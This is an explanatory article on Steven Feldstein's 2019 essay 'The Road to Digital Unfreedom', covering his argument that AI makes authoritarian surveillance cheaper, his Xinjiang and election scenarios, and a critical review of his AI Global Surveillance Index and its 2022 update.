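# Steven Feldstein's "The Road to Digital Unfreedom: How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression"

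## What is the essay, and where did it come from?

Steven Feldstein's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom: How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) is an essay about how authoritarian governments use artificial intelligence (AI). Feldstein argues that AI lets rulers watch and intimidate their opponents at lower cost and with less reliance on police and soldiers who might turn against them. He also argues that China is spreading the technology to other governments, and that democracies should resist this spread and limit their own use of the same tools.

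The essay's wider subject is what researchers call digital repression, the use of digital technology to monitor, censor, mislead or intimidate people to deter challenges to a government. Feldstein writes mostly about AI surveillance, in which software such as facial recognition or a pattern-finding algorithm does monitoring that people once did. He covers disinformation and faked video more briefly.

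### The January 2019 issue

The essay appeared in the Journal of Democracy, a quarterly aimed at general readers as well as scholars, in volume 30, issue 1, pages 40 to 52. The full English text is behind a paywall, but the journal's Portuguese edition, Journal of Democracy em Português, has a free, complete translation, *O caminho para a falta de liberdade digital* (2019).

Four consecutive articles shared the title "The Road to Digital Unfreedom", and Feldstein's, the third, was subtitled *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*. The first, *The Threat of Postmodern Totalitarianism*, was by Larry Diamond (2019), a senior fellow at Stanford and founding coeditor of the journal. He argued that social media and newer digital tools could feed a new kind of totalitarianism, with China's surveillance projects as the vivid example. In the second, *Three Painful Truths About Social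 Media*, Ronald Deibert (2019), who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, argued that the platforms depend on surveillance of their users, that users accept this without fully understanding it, and that the result helps authoritarian practices spread. The fourth, *President Xi's Surveillance State*, was by Xiao Qiang (2019), a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It described how the Chinese authorities were combining internet censorship with face and voice recognition, DNA collection and a planned system of "social credit" scores.

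The neighbouring articles cover in more depth some subjects that Feldstein treats briefly. Xiao describes the Chinese system from the inside, including a network of 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017, whereas Feldstein tries to explain in general why any autocrat would want such tools. Deibert explains that much of the data comes from companies that collect detailed personal information to sell advertising, and that a government that gains access to it has much of the work of surveillance already done.

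### The journal and its owner

In 2019 the journal belonged to the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a foundation in Washington that gives grants to civic groups, independent media, labour organisations and others working for democracy abroad. Marc Plattner called NED the journal's "parent organization" in *Democracy Embattled* (2020), his farewell as coeditor.

Congress describes NED, in the U.S. Code title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, as a private, nonprofit corporation and not an agency of the United States government, but the same chapter provides for an annual federal grant to it. Most of NED's money comes from the government, as Michael Igoe (2026) notes in *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat*. The yearly sum was $180 million when Feldstein's essay appeared. In December 2019 the House of Representatives approved an increase to $300 million, according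 to the National Democratic Institute (NDI), one of the four organisations that NED funds as core grantees. In *Freedom Is a Strategic Investment*, NED's president, Damon Wilson (2026), told a House subcommittee that NED had given out $271 million in the 2025 fiscal year for more than 1,550 projects in over 90 countries. The work he listed included research on mass detention and forced labour in Xinjiang, the Chinese region that is Feldstein's most detailed real example.

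This background matters because some of Feldstein's advice matches what NED does. He wants democracies to give civil society groups in repressive countries more money, training and technical support, and he treats China's export of AI as a serious long-term threat. In their *Statement of Editorial Independence*, an undated text from the period when NED housed the journal, the editors wrote that they "act freely and independently" and that funders take no part in commissioning authors, developing essays or editing manuscripts. If that was the practice in 2019, NED was not involved in producing the essay. But Feldstein, the journal and NED were all committed to promoting democracy, and Feldstein is open about writing for that purpose.

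The arrangement has since ended. In May 2026 the journal began a partnership with Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. The centre's director told the student newspaper that the journal had left NED and was now an independent organisation (Charlie Goldberg, 2026, *Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law begins partnership*).

### The author

Feldstein came to the subject from government, where he was deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor from 2014 to 2017. When the essay came out, he taught at Boise State University as an associate professor. He also had a nonresident fellowship at a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he is now a senior fellow and runs the program on democracy, conflict and governance.

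Feldstein's chair at Boise State is named for Frank and Bethine Church. As a senator, Frank Church led the 1975 investigation into abuses by American intelligence agencies, which Feldstein cites in the essay as a warning that democracies, too, have used surveillance against activists and protesters. More than a third of the essay concerns policy, which reflects his years in government. This part covers rules for the use of AI at home, international guidelines that China and other authoritarian governments could not capture, and regular contact between policy specialists and the engineers who build the systems.

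### What Feldstein means by AI

In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, the excerpt that Carnegie put online, Feldstein (2019) declines to settle on a definition of AI. He mentions the common view that the aim is to make machines intelligent, as well as the view of the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, who thinks comparisons with human minds are unhelpful. Kaplan focuses instead on a computer's ability to draw "appropriate generalizations in a timely fashion" from limited data.

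Feldstein then leaves the dispute alone and turns to the practical effects of technologies that three developments had made possible:

- more data, from public and private sources;
- better machine learning, the statistical method by which a system works through a set of data, over and over, to find a rule that explains the data or predicts new cases;
- faster computer processing.

Surveillance needs data, machine learning and fast processors together. A city's cameras produce far more video than any police force can watch. Machine learning can turn a large set of labelled photographs into a program that matches faces, and fast processors let the program run on live images while the person is still in the street. The same combination lets software search social media for signs of opposition activity, which is Feldstein's other leading example. Large language models, the technology behind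 today's chatbots, do not appear in the essay.

Feldstein gives two reasons for singling out AI from the other digital tools autocrats have. First, he sees it as a "higher-order capability that integrates and enhances the functions of other technologies". For example, a database of identity photographs, a camera network and a register of phone numbers are each of limited use to a secret police, but software that links them can follow one person through all three. Second, he thought policymakers had not yet seriously faced what AI could do in the hands of a repressive government.

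Feldstein's boundary between AI and other technologies is not entirely clear. He lists advanced biometrics, state hacking and techniques for distorting information as separate technologies that governments often use in tandem with AI. But facial recognition, which appears in all of his opening cases, is a form of biometrics, since it identifies people by measuring their bodies. He also doesn't say how much of a surveillance system has to be automated before it counts as AI. Anyone who wants to test his claims has to decide this themselves, and they will find far less AI surveillance with a strict definition than with a loose one.

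### Malaysia, Singapore and Zimbabwe

The essay opens with three cases from 2018, all of them plans or deals rather than systems with a record of use.

In Malaysia, the Auxiliary Force, a branch of the Royal Malaysia Police Cooperative, announced a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu Technology to give its officers facial recognition. Software would compare faces captured by body cameras with images in a central database. The head of the force called this a "significant step forward" for public security. He said the force intended, at a later stage, for the cameras to alert officers immediately when someone on a criminal watch list came into view.

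Singapore's government had announced plans for a pilot project and aimed eventually to put facial recognition on every public lamppost. Feldstein writes that the project is "ostensibly" for its official purposes of analyzing crowds and supporting antiterror operations. He cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which warned that governments could use the technology against political opponents and free expression. He also writes that Singapore "soon followed suit" after Malaysia, but the press reports in his notes don't establish that order. The Reuters story on Singapore is dated 13 April 2018, and the South China Morning Post story on Malaysia is dated 20 April.

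For Zimbabwe, Feldstein cites a deal that CloudWalk Technology, a start-up from Guangzhou, "reportedly" signed with the government in April 2018 to supply facial recognition to the state security services and build a national image database. He seems to find this the most worrying of the projects, and he describes it in the darkest terms. CloudWalk also supplied police forces in Xinjiang, and the Zimbabwean authorities had recently put down post-election protests with violence. He places the deal within the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad.

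The cases show what some governments wanted, or said they wanted, in 2018. Feldstein reports no arrest, protest or election in which any of the three systems played a part, and he is suitably cautious about consequences, writing that CloudWalk's products "threaten to exacerbate" repression in Zimbabwe. The cases also give uneven support to his statement that China is "driving the proliferation" of AI to authoritarian and illiberal governments, because Chinese companies are the suppliers in Malaysia and Zimbabwe but he names no supplier for Singapore.

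### Four terms from political science

Feldstein builds his argument on an existing account of how dictatorships survive. He writes that most undemocratic governments, whether one-party states, military regimes or personal dictatorships, stay in power through a mixture of coercion and co-optation.

Coercion means threatening and intimidating potential rivals. It includes arrest, violence, and harassment that persuades people to give up before an arrest is necessary. Co-optation means keeping potential rivals loyal with money, posts or other benefits. A general who receives a ministry, or a businessman who receives a state contract, has something to lose if the government falls. Feldstein writes almost entirely about coercion. He mentions co-optation only in passing, when he suggests that officials could use AI to find influential social media users and recruit them to spread disinformation.

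A ruler who chooses coercion needs people to carry it out, which creates what economists call a principal-agent problem: the people who act for you (the agents) may not serve your interests (the principal's). An estate manager, for example, may pocket an absentee landlord's rents. The problem is more dangerous for a dictator, because the agents are armed. Feldstein draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik, who observed in a 2012 book on authoritarian rule that the resources security forces use to suppress the opposition also enable them to act against the regime. The ruler therefore has to weigh the threat from the opposition against the threat from the security forces. Feldstein's central claim is that AI eases this choice by reducing the number of people a ruler must rely on.

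The last term, the chilling effect, describes people censoring themselves because they believe they may be watched. Feldstein imagines citizens who know that software is reading all their messages and will report criticism of the government. Most of them will conform without anyone having to use physical force. Even a system that works badly can produce this effect if people think it works well. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of messages people don't send and protests they don't organise.

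### How the essay first circulated

Carnegie posted its excerpt on 9 January 2019. It covers the three cases and the discussion of AI but stops before the main argument about cost and loyalty. The whole January issue was free on Project MUSE, an online library of scholarly journals, until 15 February, according to Democracy Digest's *Digital technologies transforming authoritarian arsenal, reshaping democratic politics*. In March, two other contributors, Deibert and Xiao, discussed the theme with NED staff.

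Feldstein also wrote a short version, "How artificial intelligence systems could threaten democracy", for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The Indian magazine Down To Earth lists an article by him with the same title. In April 2019 he followed the essay with a related paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, whose abstract describes the advantages he believes AI gives autocrats.

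The Portuguese translation appeared in the Journal of Democracy em Português in May 2019, in an issue that also included Deibert's article. It keeps all 27 endnotes and is generally close to the original, but at least one mistranslation changes the meaning. Feldstein wrote that Singapore's lamppost project was "ostensibly" for crowd analysis and antiterror work. The translation has *claramente* ("clearly"), which removes his doubt about the official explanation.

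The notes to *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Democracy*, a podcast interview about the essay, call it a "groundbreaking research paper". That overstates its original research. Ten of the 27 endnotes cite newspapers, news agencies or magazines, and Feldstein's only data work was to update existing figures on how dictators lose power, with the political scientist Erica Frantz. He published his first count of governments using AI surveillance, the AI Global Surveillance Index, in September 2019, eight months after the essay.

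## How does the essay argue that AI makes repression cheaper?

Feldstein makes this argument in a few pages in the middle of the essay. In the complete text in Journal of Democracy em Português, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most undemocratic rulers rely on coercion as well as co-optation.
2. Coercion needs many paid people, and its cost grows over time.
3. This creates the principal-agent problem, which grows as the ruler relies on those people more.
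4. AI automates much of their work, so the ruler needs fewer of them. It can also cover far more of the population than human watchers, who have limited time and attention.
5. The chilling effect reduces the need for violence.

Feldstein concludes that repression with AI takes fewer people, less physical harassment and less money than conventional repression, and can still have a wider effect.

The danger from a ruler's own forces is well documented. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, found that the military took part, directly or indirectly, in about 30 percent of all authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008. But the danger varies greatly between countries. Soldiers helped to remove or install about two-thirds of Latin American leaders in that period, while the communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe kept firm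 control of their armed forces for most of their existence. Feldstein discusses China more than any other country. If its Communist Party has similar control, AI's help with loyalty is less useful there than in countries where the military is a greater threat.

Feldstein gives less evidence for what AI adds. He cites only one source for the sentence saying that AI lowers costs and eases the loyalty problem, a 2006 article by Lucan Way and Steven Levitsky on coercion after the Cold War. The article is older than the systems he describes, so it can support his account of coercion but not his claim about AI.

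It is also unclear how far AI replaces security forces rather than just helping them. In *How artificial intelligence systems could threaten democracy* (2019), the short version he wrote for The Conversation, Feldstein describes AI helping internal security forces get through posts, texts, emails and phone calls more quickly. This may let the police catch more people without making the force any smaller. The force may even become more dangerous to the ruler, since the officers who run the system can look up the ruler's allies as easily as the opposition.

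The chilling effect doesn't depend on AI either. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, produced it with human informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) describes the Stasi's preference for "silent" methods over open prosecution, and an atmosphere of suspicion that one writer compared to a "scratching t-shirt". But AI might change how many people a government can plausibly claim to be watching.

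### Who removes dictators?

Feldstein supports the argument with figures on how autocrats lose power. Coups ended 48.6 percent of autocrats' tenures from 1946 to 1988, but only 13 percent from 1989 to 2017. In the later period, popular revolts and election defeats were the most common ways autocrats lost power, and civil wars also removed more of them than coups did.

This shift makes monitoring the public more valuable. A coup usually involves a small number of officers, and the ruler knows most of them by name. He can promote them, move them around or have a few trusted people spy on them. A mass protest can start with people he has never heard of, and any of several million citizens might join. Watching them all would take an enormous staff, but Feldstein thinks AI can do this kind of work cheaply. He expects rulers to put more resources into controlling popular movements and rigging elections.

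Other researchers had noticed the same change. The editor's note to Andrea Kendall-Taylor's Lawfare essay *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* describes coups as the traditional danger to dictators and the Arab Spring as the event that renewed attention to popular protest. Feldstein has kept to this view. In *The other AI*, John Jamesen Gould introduces a 2023 interview with him by explaining that autocrats still see their own people, in revolt or at the polls, as the biggest threat to their power.

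The percentages are shares of all removals, so they don't measure how likely a ruler was to be removed in any given year. Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, quoted in Democracy Digest, found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then. Revolt can therefore be a leading cause of removal even as removals become rarer. The essay also switches between rulers leaving office and regimes ending, but a general who overthrows another general may leave the regime much as it was.

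These figures also somewhat weaken the point about loyalty. If coups now account for only 13 percent of removals, a ruler has less to gain from reducing his dependence on soldiers. Feldstein could reasonably answer that soldiers may still refuse or change sides when ordered to put down a large protest. But then AI's value would depend on whether it prevents the protest.

### The April 2019 restatement

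In his April 2019 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein restated the argument as three advantages for autocrats. AI helps solve the problem of disloyal agents, costs much less than traditional surveillance, and works particularly well against challenges from outside the regime.

This version is easier to test because each advantage can hold without the others. For example, an expensive system might still be worth buying if it let a ruler depend on fewer soldiers, and a cheap one might do nothing to stop a revolt. The claim about cost is also narrower, because the paper's abstract compares AI with older means of surveillance, while the essay compares it with all conventional repression, including arrests, prisons and riot police.

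### Heading off a mass protest

The essay then describes three scenarios. In the first, an imaginary one-party government faces anger over a stagnant economy and political repression, a year after spontaneous protests. It can't afford mass arrests and fears that they would set off a revolt. It decides to arrest only the opposition's leaders and most important followers, and to watch for crowds so that police can break them up early.

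AI helps the government decide whom to arrest and when to act. Software searches several databases for people who seem likely to dissent, tracks what is making the public angry, and looks for messages that suggest a protest is coming. If people protest anyway, software connected to cameras can estimate the size of the crowd and look for wanted people.

Repression still takes a lot of human work. Officials buy spyware or hire hackers to get into private conversations, officers make the arrests, and others stay on alert to disperse crowds. Some of the technology, such as that used to knock a protest campaign offline, isn't strictly AI.

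Most of the saving here comes from arresting fewer people. The government can't safely cut its police by much, because it needs them if the software misses a protest, which is when their loyalty matters most.

Russia later did something similar. Gould cites a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases, which found that police had used camera footage and facial recognition in the arrests of hundreds of people. At first, the police identified people who had already joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began stopping protesters before they could demonstrate.

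### Controlling a restive province

The second scenario concerns a distant province where an ethnic minority makes up much of the population and the central government has never had much legitimacy. Feldstein's example is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the authorities have targeted Uyghurs and other Muslims.

The authorities in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police program that gathers information about residents in one place. It draws on security cameras, devices that identify nearby phones and laptops, vehicle and identity checks, and health and bank records. Algorithms search the data for patterns that the authorities regard as signs of risk. The security forces can indefinitely detain anyone the software flags.

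AI combines these records and produces names, and officials do much of the remaining work. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that officials use to connect to the platform. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes how the system flags people to officials, who detain some of them and send them to political education camps and other facilities.

Feldstein concedes that the system probably produced a significant number of false positives, and notes that outsiders don't know the confidence threshold at which the software flags someone. In *We Need to Get Smart About How Governments Use AI*, a question-and-answer piece from the same month, Feldstein (2019) adds that even well-trained machine learning systems make mistakes, and that it gets harder to follow how they produce a result as they become more complex. A police officer in Xinjiang may therefore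 be unable to check why the software flagged someone.

These mistakes do terrible harm to the people detained. They also reduce the savings from targeted arrests, because every harmless detainee needs guards and a place to sleep. Their effect on fear is uncertain. People who can't tell what the software is looking for may become more careful about everything, or they may decide that obedience won't protect them.

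The larger difficulty for Feldstein's argument is that Xinjiang employed so many people. He reports that the authorities ran camps thought to hold a million or more prisoners, placed police posts a few dozen metres apart in some districts, and staffed them with tens of thousands of security personnel. His source for the policing is the Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo*, a 2017 article by Adrian Zenz and James Leibold about the official who became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. They counted 90,866 security jobs the region advertised in the year after his arrival, nearly twelve times the number in 2009. About 95 percent were for assistant police, to staff an estimated 7,500 small neighbourhood stations. In a sample of 12 recruitment rounds for assistant police in 2017, the region filled an average of 63 percent of the jobs.

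So in Xinjiang, AI supplemented manpower. The recruitment also involved a good deal of co-optation. Zenz and Leibold found that Uyghurs and other minorities got a large proportion of the lower-ranking security jobs, which paid around 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, well above the 3,133 yuan that small private employers in the region had paid in 2015. The government was paying members of the group it trusted least to watch their own communities, and it seems to have accepted a worse principal-agent problem in exchange for better coverage and some goodwill.

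### Discrediting opponents in an election

In the third scenario, an autocratic government's constitution requires it to hold an election. The government plans to stuff ballot boxes and suppress votes in the usual way, and it also wants to damage its opponents' reputations.

Feldstein thinks AI can help governments spread their messages, tailor them to particular people and find popular social media users officials might recruit. It can also produce fake video and audio. He describes a method in which one system makes forgeries, another tries to detect them, and the feedback helps the first make more convincing ones. In the question-and-answer piece, he imagines an incumbent in a close race spreading doctored videos of opponents making inflammatory remarks.

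People choose the targets, approach the social media users and stuff the ballot boxes. Feldstein's real examples also relied on human labour. They are Russia's efforts to influence the 2016 American election and the Saudi "troll armies" that harassed dissidents such as the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He presents them as the kind of campaign that AI could make easier, but gives no figures for how much labour it would save.

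This scenario is only loosely connected to the rest of the argument. Disinformation may help a ruler survive an election, but it doesn't reduce his dependence on soldiers. It also works differently from the chilling effect, which requires people to know about the surveillance, because a fake video is most useful when nobody realises that the government made it.

### What would the same control cost without AI?

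Feldstein's figures on cost all come from Xinjiang, apart from a comparison with the Stasi in an endnote. The region's allocation for security-related investment reportedly rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017 alone. Feldstein accepts that this is a lot of money, but he says it is trivial next to what a comparable system would have cost without AI. He doesn't calculate what that system would have cost, so his central claim about cost is an assertion.

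The $1 billion was also well short of Xinjiang's total security spending. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Domestic Security Spending* (2018), also by Zenz, puts the official figure at 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 and 57.95 billion in 2017, or about $9.2 billion at the exchange rate he uses. Much of the increase had little to do with AI. The Japan Times (2018) reported that spending on security-related construction alone rose by nearly 20 billion yuan in 2017. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, the budget analysis behind that report, attributes the justice system's extra funding mainly to its growing role in "re-education".

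Feldstein's claim is about the cost of a given amount of control, so rising spending doesn't refute it. The authorities in Xinjiang may have gotten much more control for their money than they could have before. To find out, we would need to know how much the same control would cost using people alone.

The Stasi's size provides a rough way to estimate this. Feldstein writes in an endnote that its informers equalled about 1 percent of East Germany's population. The same share of Xinjiang's population, which he puts at roughly 21 million, would be about 210,000 people. Lichter and colleagues report that in the 1980s the Stasi had 175,000 informers, or 1.05 percent of the population, and about 85,000 regular employees, or 0.5 percent. The table shows these shares applied to Xinjiang, assuming that everyone earned the 4,700 yuan a month that Zenz and Leibold report, converted at 6.3 yuan to the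 dollar.

| | Share of population | Equivalent in Xinjiang | Wages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informers | about 1% | 210,000 | about $1.9 billion |
| Regular employees | 0.5% | 105,000 | about $0.9 billion |

The total is about $2.8 billion a year. Xinjiang would have spent more than that in nine months if it had kept up its reported investment of more than $1 billion a quarter. The estimate for informers is also much too high, because the Stasi's informers kept their regular jobs and didn't need a full wage.

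This is only a rough comparison. Wages are paid every year, while cameras and computers last for several. The investment figure may include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Informers also couldn't have combined a whole region's phone, bank and travel records, so a comparable human system might need many more people than the Stasi had. But the numbers are close enough that Feldstein needed to show his calculations.

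Repression in Xinjiang was also labour-intensive. The security jobs advertised there in a single year equalled about 0.4 percent of the region's population. That is not far below the Stasi's staffing, which was 0.5 percent of East Germany's population, although the Stasi figure leaves out ordinary police.

Feldstein's endnote says the Stasi's network had large and continuing economic costs, and cites the study by Lichter and colleagues. That study measures the damage that spying did to the people who lived with it, although in context the endnote seems to mean the expense of running the network. The researchers compared counties on either side of East Germany's internal borders, where regional Stasi offices had chosen different levels of spying while economic policy came from Berlin. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers less, had fewer close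 friends and earned less. Unemployment was higher there, and more people moved away.

Lichter and colleagues think these effects probably don't depend on the technology a government uses. If so, AI wouldn't prevent the economic harm, however much it saved on wages. Zenz and Leibold describe similar harm in Xinjiang, where checkpoints and security requirements raised the cost of doing business. A local businessman told them that many firms had gone bankrupt.

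## Who buys and sells AI surveillance, and what did Feldstein's index find?

Feldstein expects systems like Xinjiang's to spread beyond China. In the second half of the essay, as translated in Journal of Democracy em Português, he discusses how AI surveillance might spread and what democracies should do about it.

Feldstein argues that the Chinese government has strategic reasons to promote AI surveillance technology abroad. The more other governments rule as China does, the less they threaten its position. A government that needs Chinese equipment to control its people will also come under pressure to align its policies with China's interests. His first example is a network of safe cities in Pakistan, which use linked cameras, sensors and command centres for policing. His second is facial recognition software for the authorities in Argentina, which is an awkward example of authoritarian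 influence because the country is a democracy.

Feldstein sees much more danger in fragile democracies, such as Poland, Hungary and the Philippines, than in established ones. A government that fears losing the next election has an obvious use for tools that track its opponents. If AI works for the first autocracies that try it, other governments may copy them.

Established democracies face the same temptation, but Feldstein considers them better protected because they have checks and balances and their citizens have successfully fought surveillance abuses before. He also worries about unintended harm. For example, biased policing can skew arrest records, and software trained on those records may then wrongly predict more crime by Black Americans.

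### Advice to democracies

Feldstein wants democracies to start by limiting their own use of AI surveillance and regulating the companies involved, although he admits that regulators are often years behind the technology. He suggests modeling international rules on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Companies and civil society groups would help write the rules, which would have to be flexible enough to cover new inventions.

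Feldstein says many civil society groups in repressive countries have moved their work online without using encryption or other widely available security tools, so they need training as well as money. He thinks groups in democracies should act as watchdogs, and he praises the news organisation ProPublica for exposing bias in software that American courts and police use. He also thinks engineers should share responsibility for protecting human rights and should discuss possible abuses with policy specialists early in a system's design.

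Feldstein says little about how to stop the exports. He wants Western policymakers to give much higher priority to opposing China's efforts, but he doesn't explain how they could persuade a government like Zimbabwe's to turn down a system it wants. He was more direct about this in *Dark Arts* (2023), a version of his interview with Gould. He compared surveillance technology to conventional arms rather than nuclear weapons, because many companies can make it. He said restrictions can make the best tools harder and more expensive to get, but a determined government can probably buy something similar elsewhere.

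### The September 2019 index

The essay gives examples of the AI surveillance trade but no count. Feldstein provided one in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), which introduced the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, covering 176 countries.

One full-time researcher, helped by volunteers, searched public sources on each country, including news articles, company documents and reports by campaign groups. Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. The first included major newspapers and magazines such as the New York Times and the Economist, and the second was major national media. The third was blogs and other weakly supported web pages, which he used only when several other sources backed them up.

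For each country, Feldstein recorded whether there was documented evidence of three kinds of system:

- safe city platforms;
- facial recognition;
- smart policing, in which software analyses large amounts of data to help police respond to crimes or predict them.

Feldstein left out technologies, such as cloud computing, that surveillance relies on but that have many other uses. He also left out eight countries, including Belarus and Hungary, where he found some signs of AI surveillance but could not verify enough of them.

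Feldstein found at least one of these systems in 75 countries, or 43 percent of the total. Facial recognition was in 64 countries, safe city platforms in 56, and smart policing in 52 or 53 (the paper gives both figures). Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, with many countries buying from both. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14.

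The next table shows the results by type of government. The percentages are Feldstein's, and the numbers of countries come from counting the entries in his index.

| Type of government | Countries with AI surveillance | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 20 | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 25 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 20 | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 10 | 37% |

### How well do the results fit the essay?

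The index supports Feldstein's claim that China is a leading source of the technology, but it is less helpful on China's motives. In the paper, Feldstein reports that Chinese sales offers often came with cheap loans, and names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries where this mattered. In Mauritius, the Chinese government provided long-term finance on the condition that Chinese firms were hired. He also cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

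In interviews in Thailand, Feldstein found no sign of a concerted Chinese sales campaign. An interior ministry official told him that China didn't offer AI and that the Thais had to ask for it. Feldstein leaves open how far companies like Huawei act for the Chinese state and how far they simply want to make money.

The link with the Belt and Road Initiative is also weaker than it looks. Feldstein describes "considerable overlap" because 36 of the 86 countries in the initiative had significant AI surveillance. That is 42 percent, almost the same as the 43 percent for all countries. (Elsewhere he uses the figure of 36 for members with Chinese systems specifically. On that reading, members were somewhat more likely than other countries to buy from China.)

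The index shows that Chinese companies sold to liberal democracies as well as dictatorships, and that companies from democracies sold to repressive governments. This is a more mixed market than the essay's picture of authoritarian governments supplying one another. Saudi Arabia bought from Huawei, NEC and the British arms manufacturer BAE. The essay names no supplier for Singapore, but the index lists eight, including Huawei and Yitu as well as Accenture, Airbus and NEC.

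Chinese companies also supplied surveillance technology to established democracies. In France, Marseille worked with ZTE on a network of nearly a thousand cameras, and Huawei gave Valenciennes a surveillance system to demonstrate its safe city model. Feldstein concludes that the type of government is a poor predictor of who will buy AI surveillance. Military spending is a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology.

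However, the gap between 51 and 37 percent doesn't support strong conclusions. If ten closed autocracies are 37 percent of the group, the group has about 27 countries, so finding systems in four more would have closed the gap. A researcher relying on public sources is also most likely to miss systems in closed autocracies.

There is little evidence on fragile democracies. Of the three that Feldstein names in the essay, only the Philippines is among the 75 countries. Hungary is one of the eight he left out, and Poland doesn't appear. This doesn't prove him wrong, because he was warning about what such governments might do later.

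### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

The index counts China and New Zealand equally, as one country each, because it doesn't record how many cameras a government has, how often the police use them or whether they work. Feldstein thought there was too little information to score countries on intensity without introducing his own bias, which seems reasonable. But as a result, the index can't show whether AI surveillance is a large part of a country's policing or a small trial in one city.

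The index can't show abuse either, because Feldstein didn't try to separate lawful from unlawful surveillance. He writes that the presence of these tools doesn't mean a government is using them against democracy. He also says that autocracies are more prone to abuse them, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on other evidence about those countries. Feldstein also repeats the essay's argument that AI saves money and reduces reliance on security forces, but he collected no figures on spending or staff.

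Feldstein writes that the number of countries using Chinese AI surveillance rose from 18 to 47 in about a year, among the 65 countries that the campaign group Freedom House had assessed in 2018. This comparison is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. Freedom House counted countries that had bought monitoring technology or facial recognition from Chinese companies since January 2017, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with ‘Polarized Echo Chambers’ Aiding Censorship Efforts* (2018). Feldstein counted countries with any documented Chinese system, using some sources from as early as 2012. A country that bought Chinese cameras in 2015 and nothing afterwards could therefore be in his total but not in Freedom House's.

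Some of the 29 additional countries probably bought Chinese systems in that year, but the comparison doesn't show how many. Feldstein warns that it is "nearly impossible" to say which systems were in use in a specific year.

### IPVM's criticisms

For *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance, checked some of Feldstein's sources and found that he had both overcounted and undercounted.

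Some of the sources described ordinary cameras, including case studies from 2009 about basic equipment that the company Axis had supplied in China and South Korea. One Canadian source was about detecting water leaks and monitoring energy use in the city of Markham, and another was about shopping malls testing facial recognition.

IPVM argued that Feldstein had missed a huge number of sales. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its products and was selling them in almost every country. Anyone in the United States could go online and buy the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang.

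IPVM also found serious mistakes in the list of "key companies" for each country. The list for China included Axis, which did very little business there, but not Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that made 95 percent of its sales in China. IPVM thought the ranking of companies mostly reflected how well they had publicised their projects.

Feldstein accepted several of these points. He agreed that the Axis sources didn't belong, updated the index, and removed the malls from his database. He explained the Markham project had never counted towards Canada's result because he had labelled it only as a "smart city", not as a safe city. He renamed the label to make this clearer.

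In his reply about Hikvision, Feldstein said he was interested in governments using AI on a large scale. He argued that a few separate cameras in a police department are little evidence of this compared with a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to a security centre. This is a good reason to ignore most online sales. But the index has no stated minimum size, so other researchers can't tell how large a system had to be to count.

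These errors distort the supplier rankings more than they distort the total of 75 countries. One good source is enough to keep a country in the index, but a company's rank depends on Feldstein finding its work in every country where it operates.

### The 2022 update and the NED report

Feldstein published a new version in June 2022, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. The total had risen to 97 of 179 countries, or 54 percent. He found facial recognition in 78, smart policing in 69 and smart or safe city platforms in 64. A new category, social media surveillance, covered 38 countries. He excluded automated passport gates at airports and private premises such as malls.

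The increase from 75 to 97 is probably partly real, but it also reflects three more years of sources and the new category. In February 2026, the version listing 97 was still the latest in the online repository where Feldstein keeps the data, and the Carnegie Endowment's interactive map, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still showed the 2019 edition.

NED released Feldstein's report on the results, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), the day after he published the update. In it, he notes that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies. He focuses on 67 "swing states", which are weak democracies and governments that mix democratic and authoritarian features. He found AI surveillance in 44 of them, or 66 percent. The rate for all other countries works out at 47 percent. This difference fits the essay's concern about fragile democracies better than the 2019 results do. However,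 the group is broad, ranging from the Czech Republic to Singapore, and Feldstein chose its members partly by his own judgement.

Feldstein is also more doubtful that the technology works. In the essay, he had used Pakistan's safe cities to show China's reach, but he now presents them as a disappointment. The government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". Such a system could still have a chilling effect, but Feldstein does not measure whether it did.

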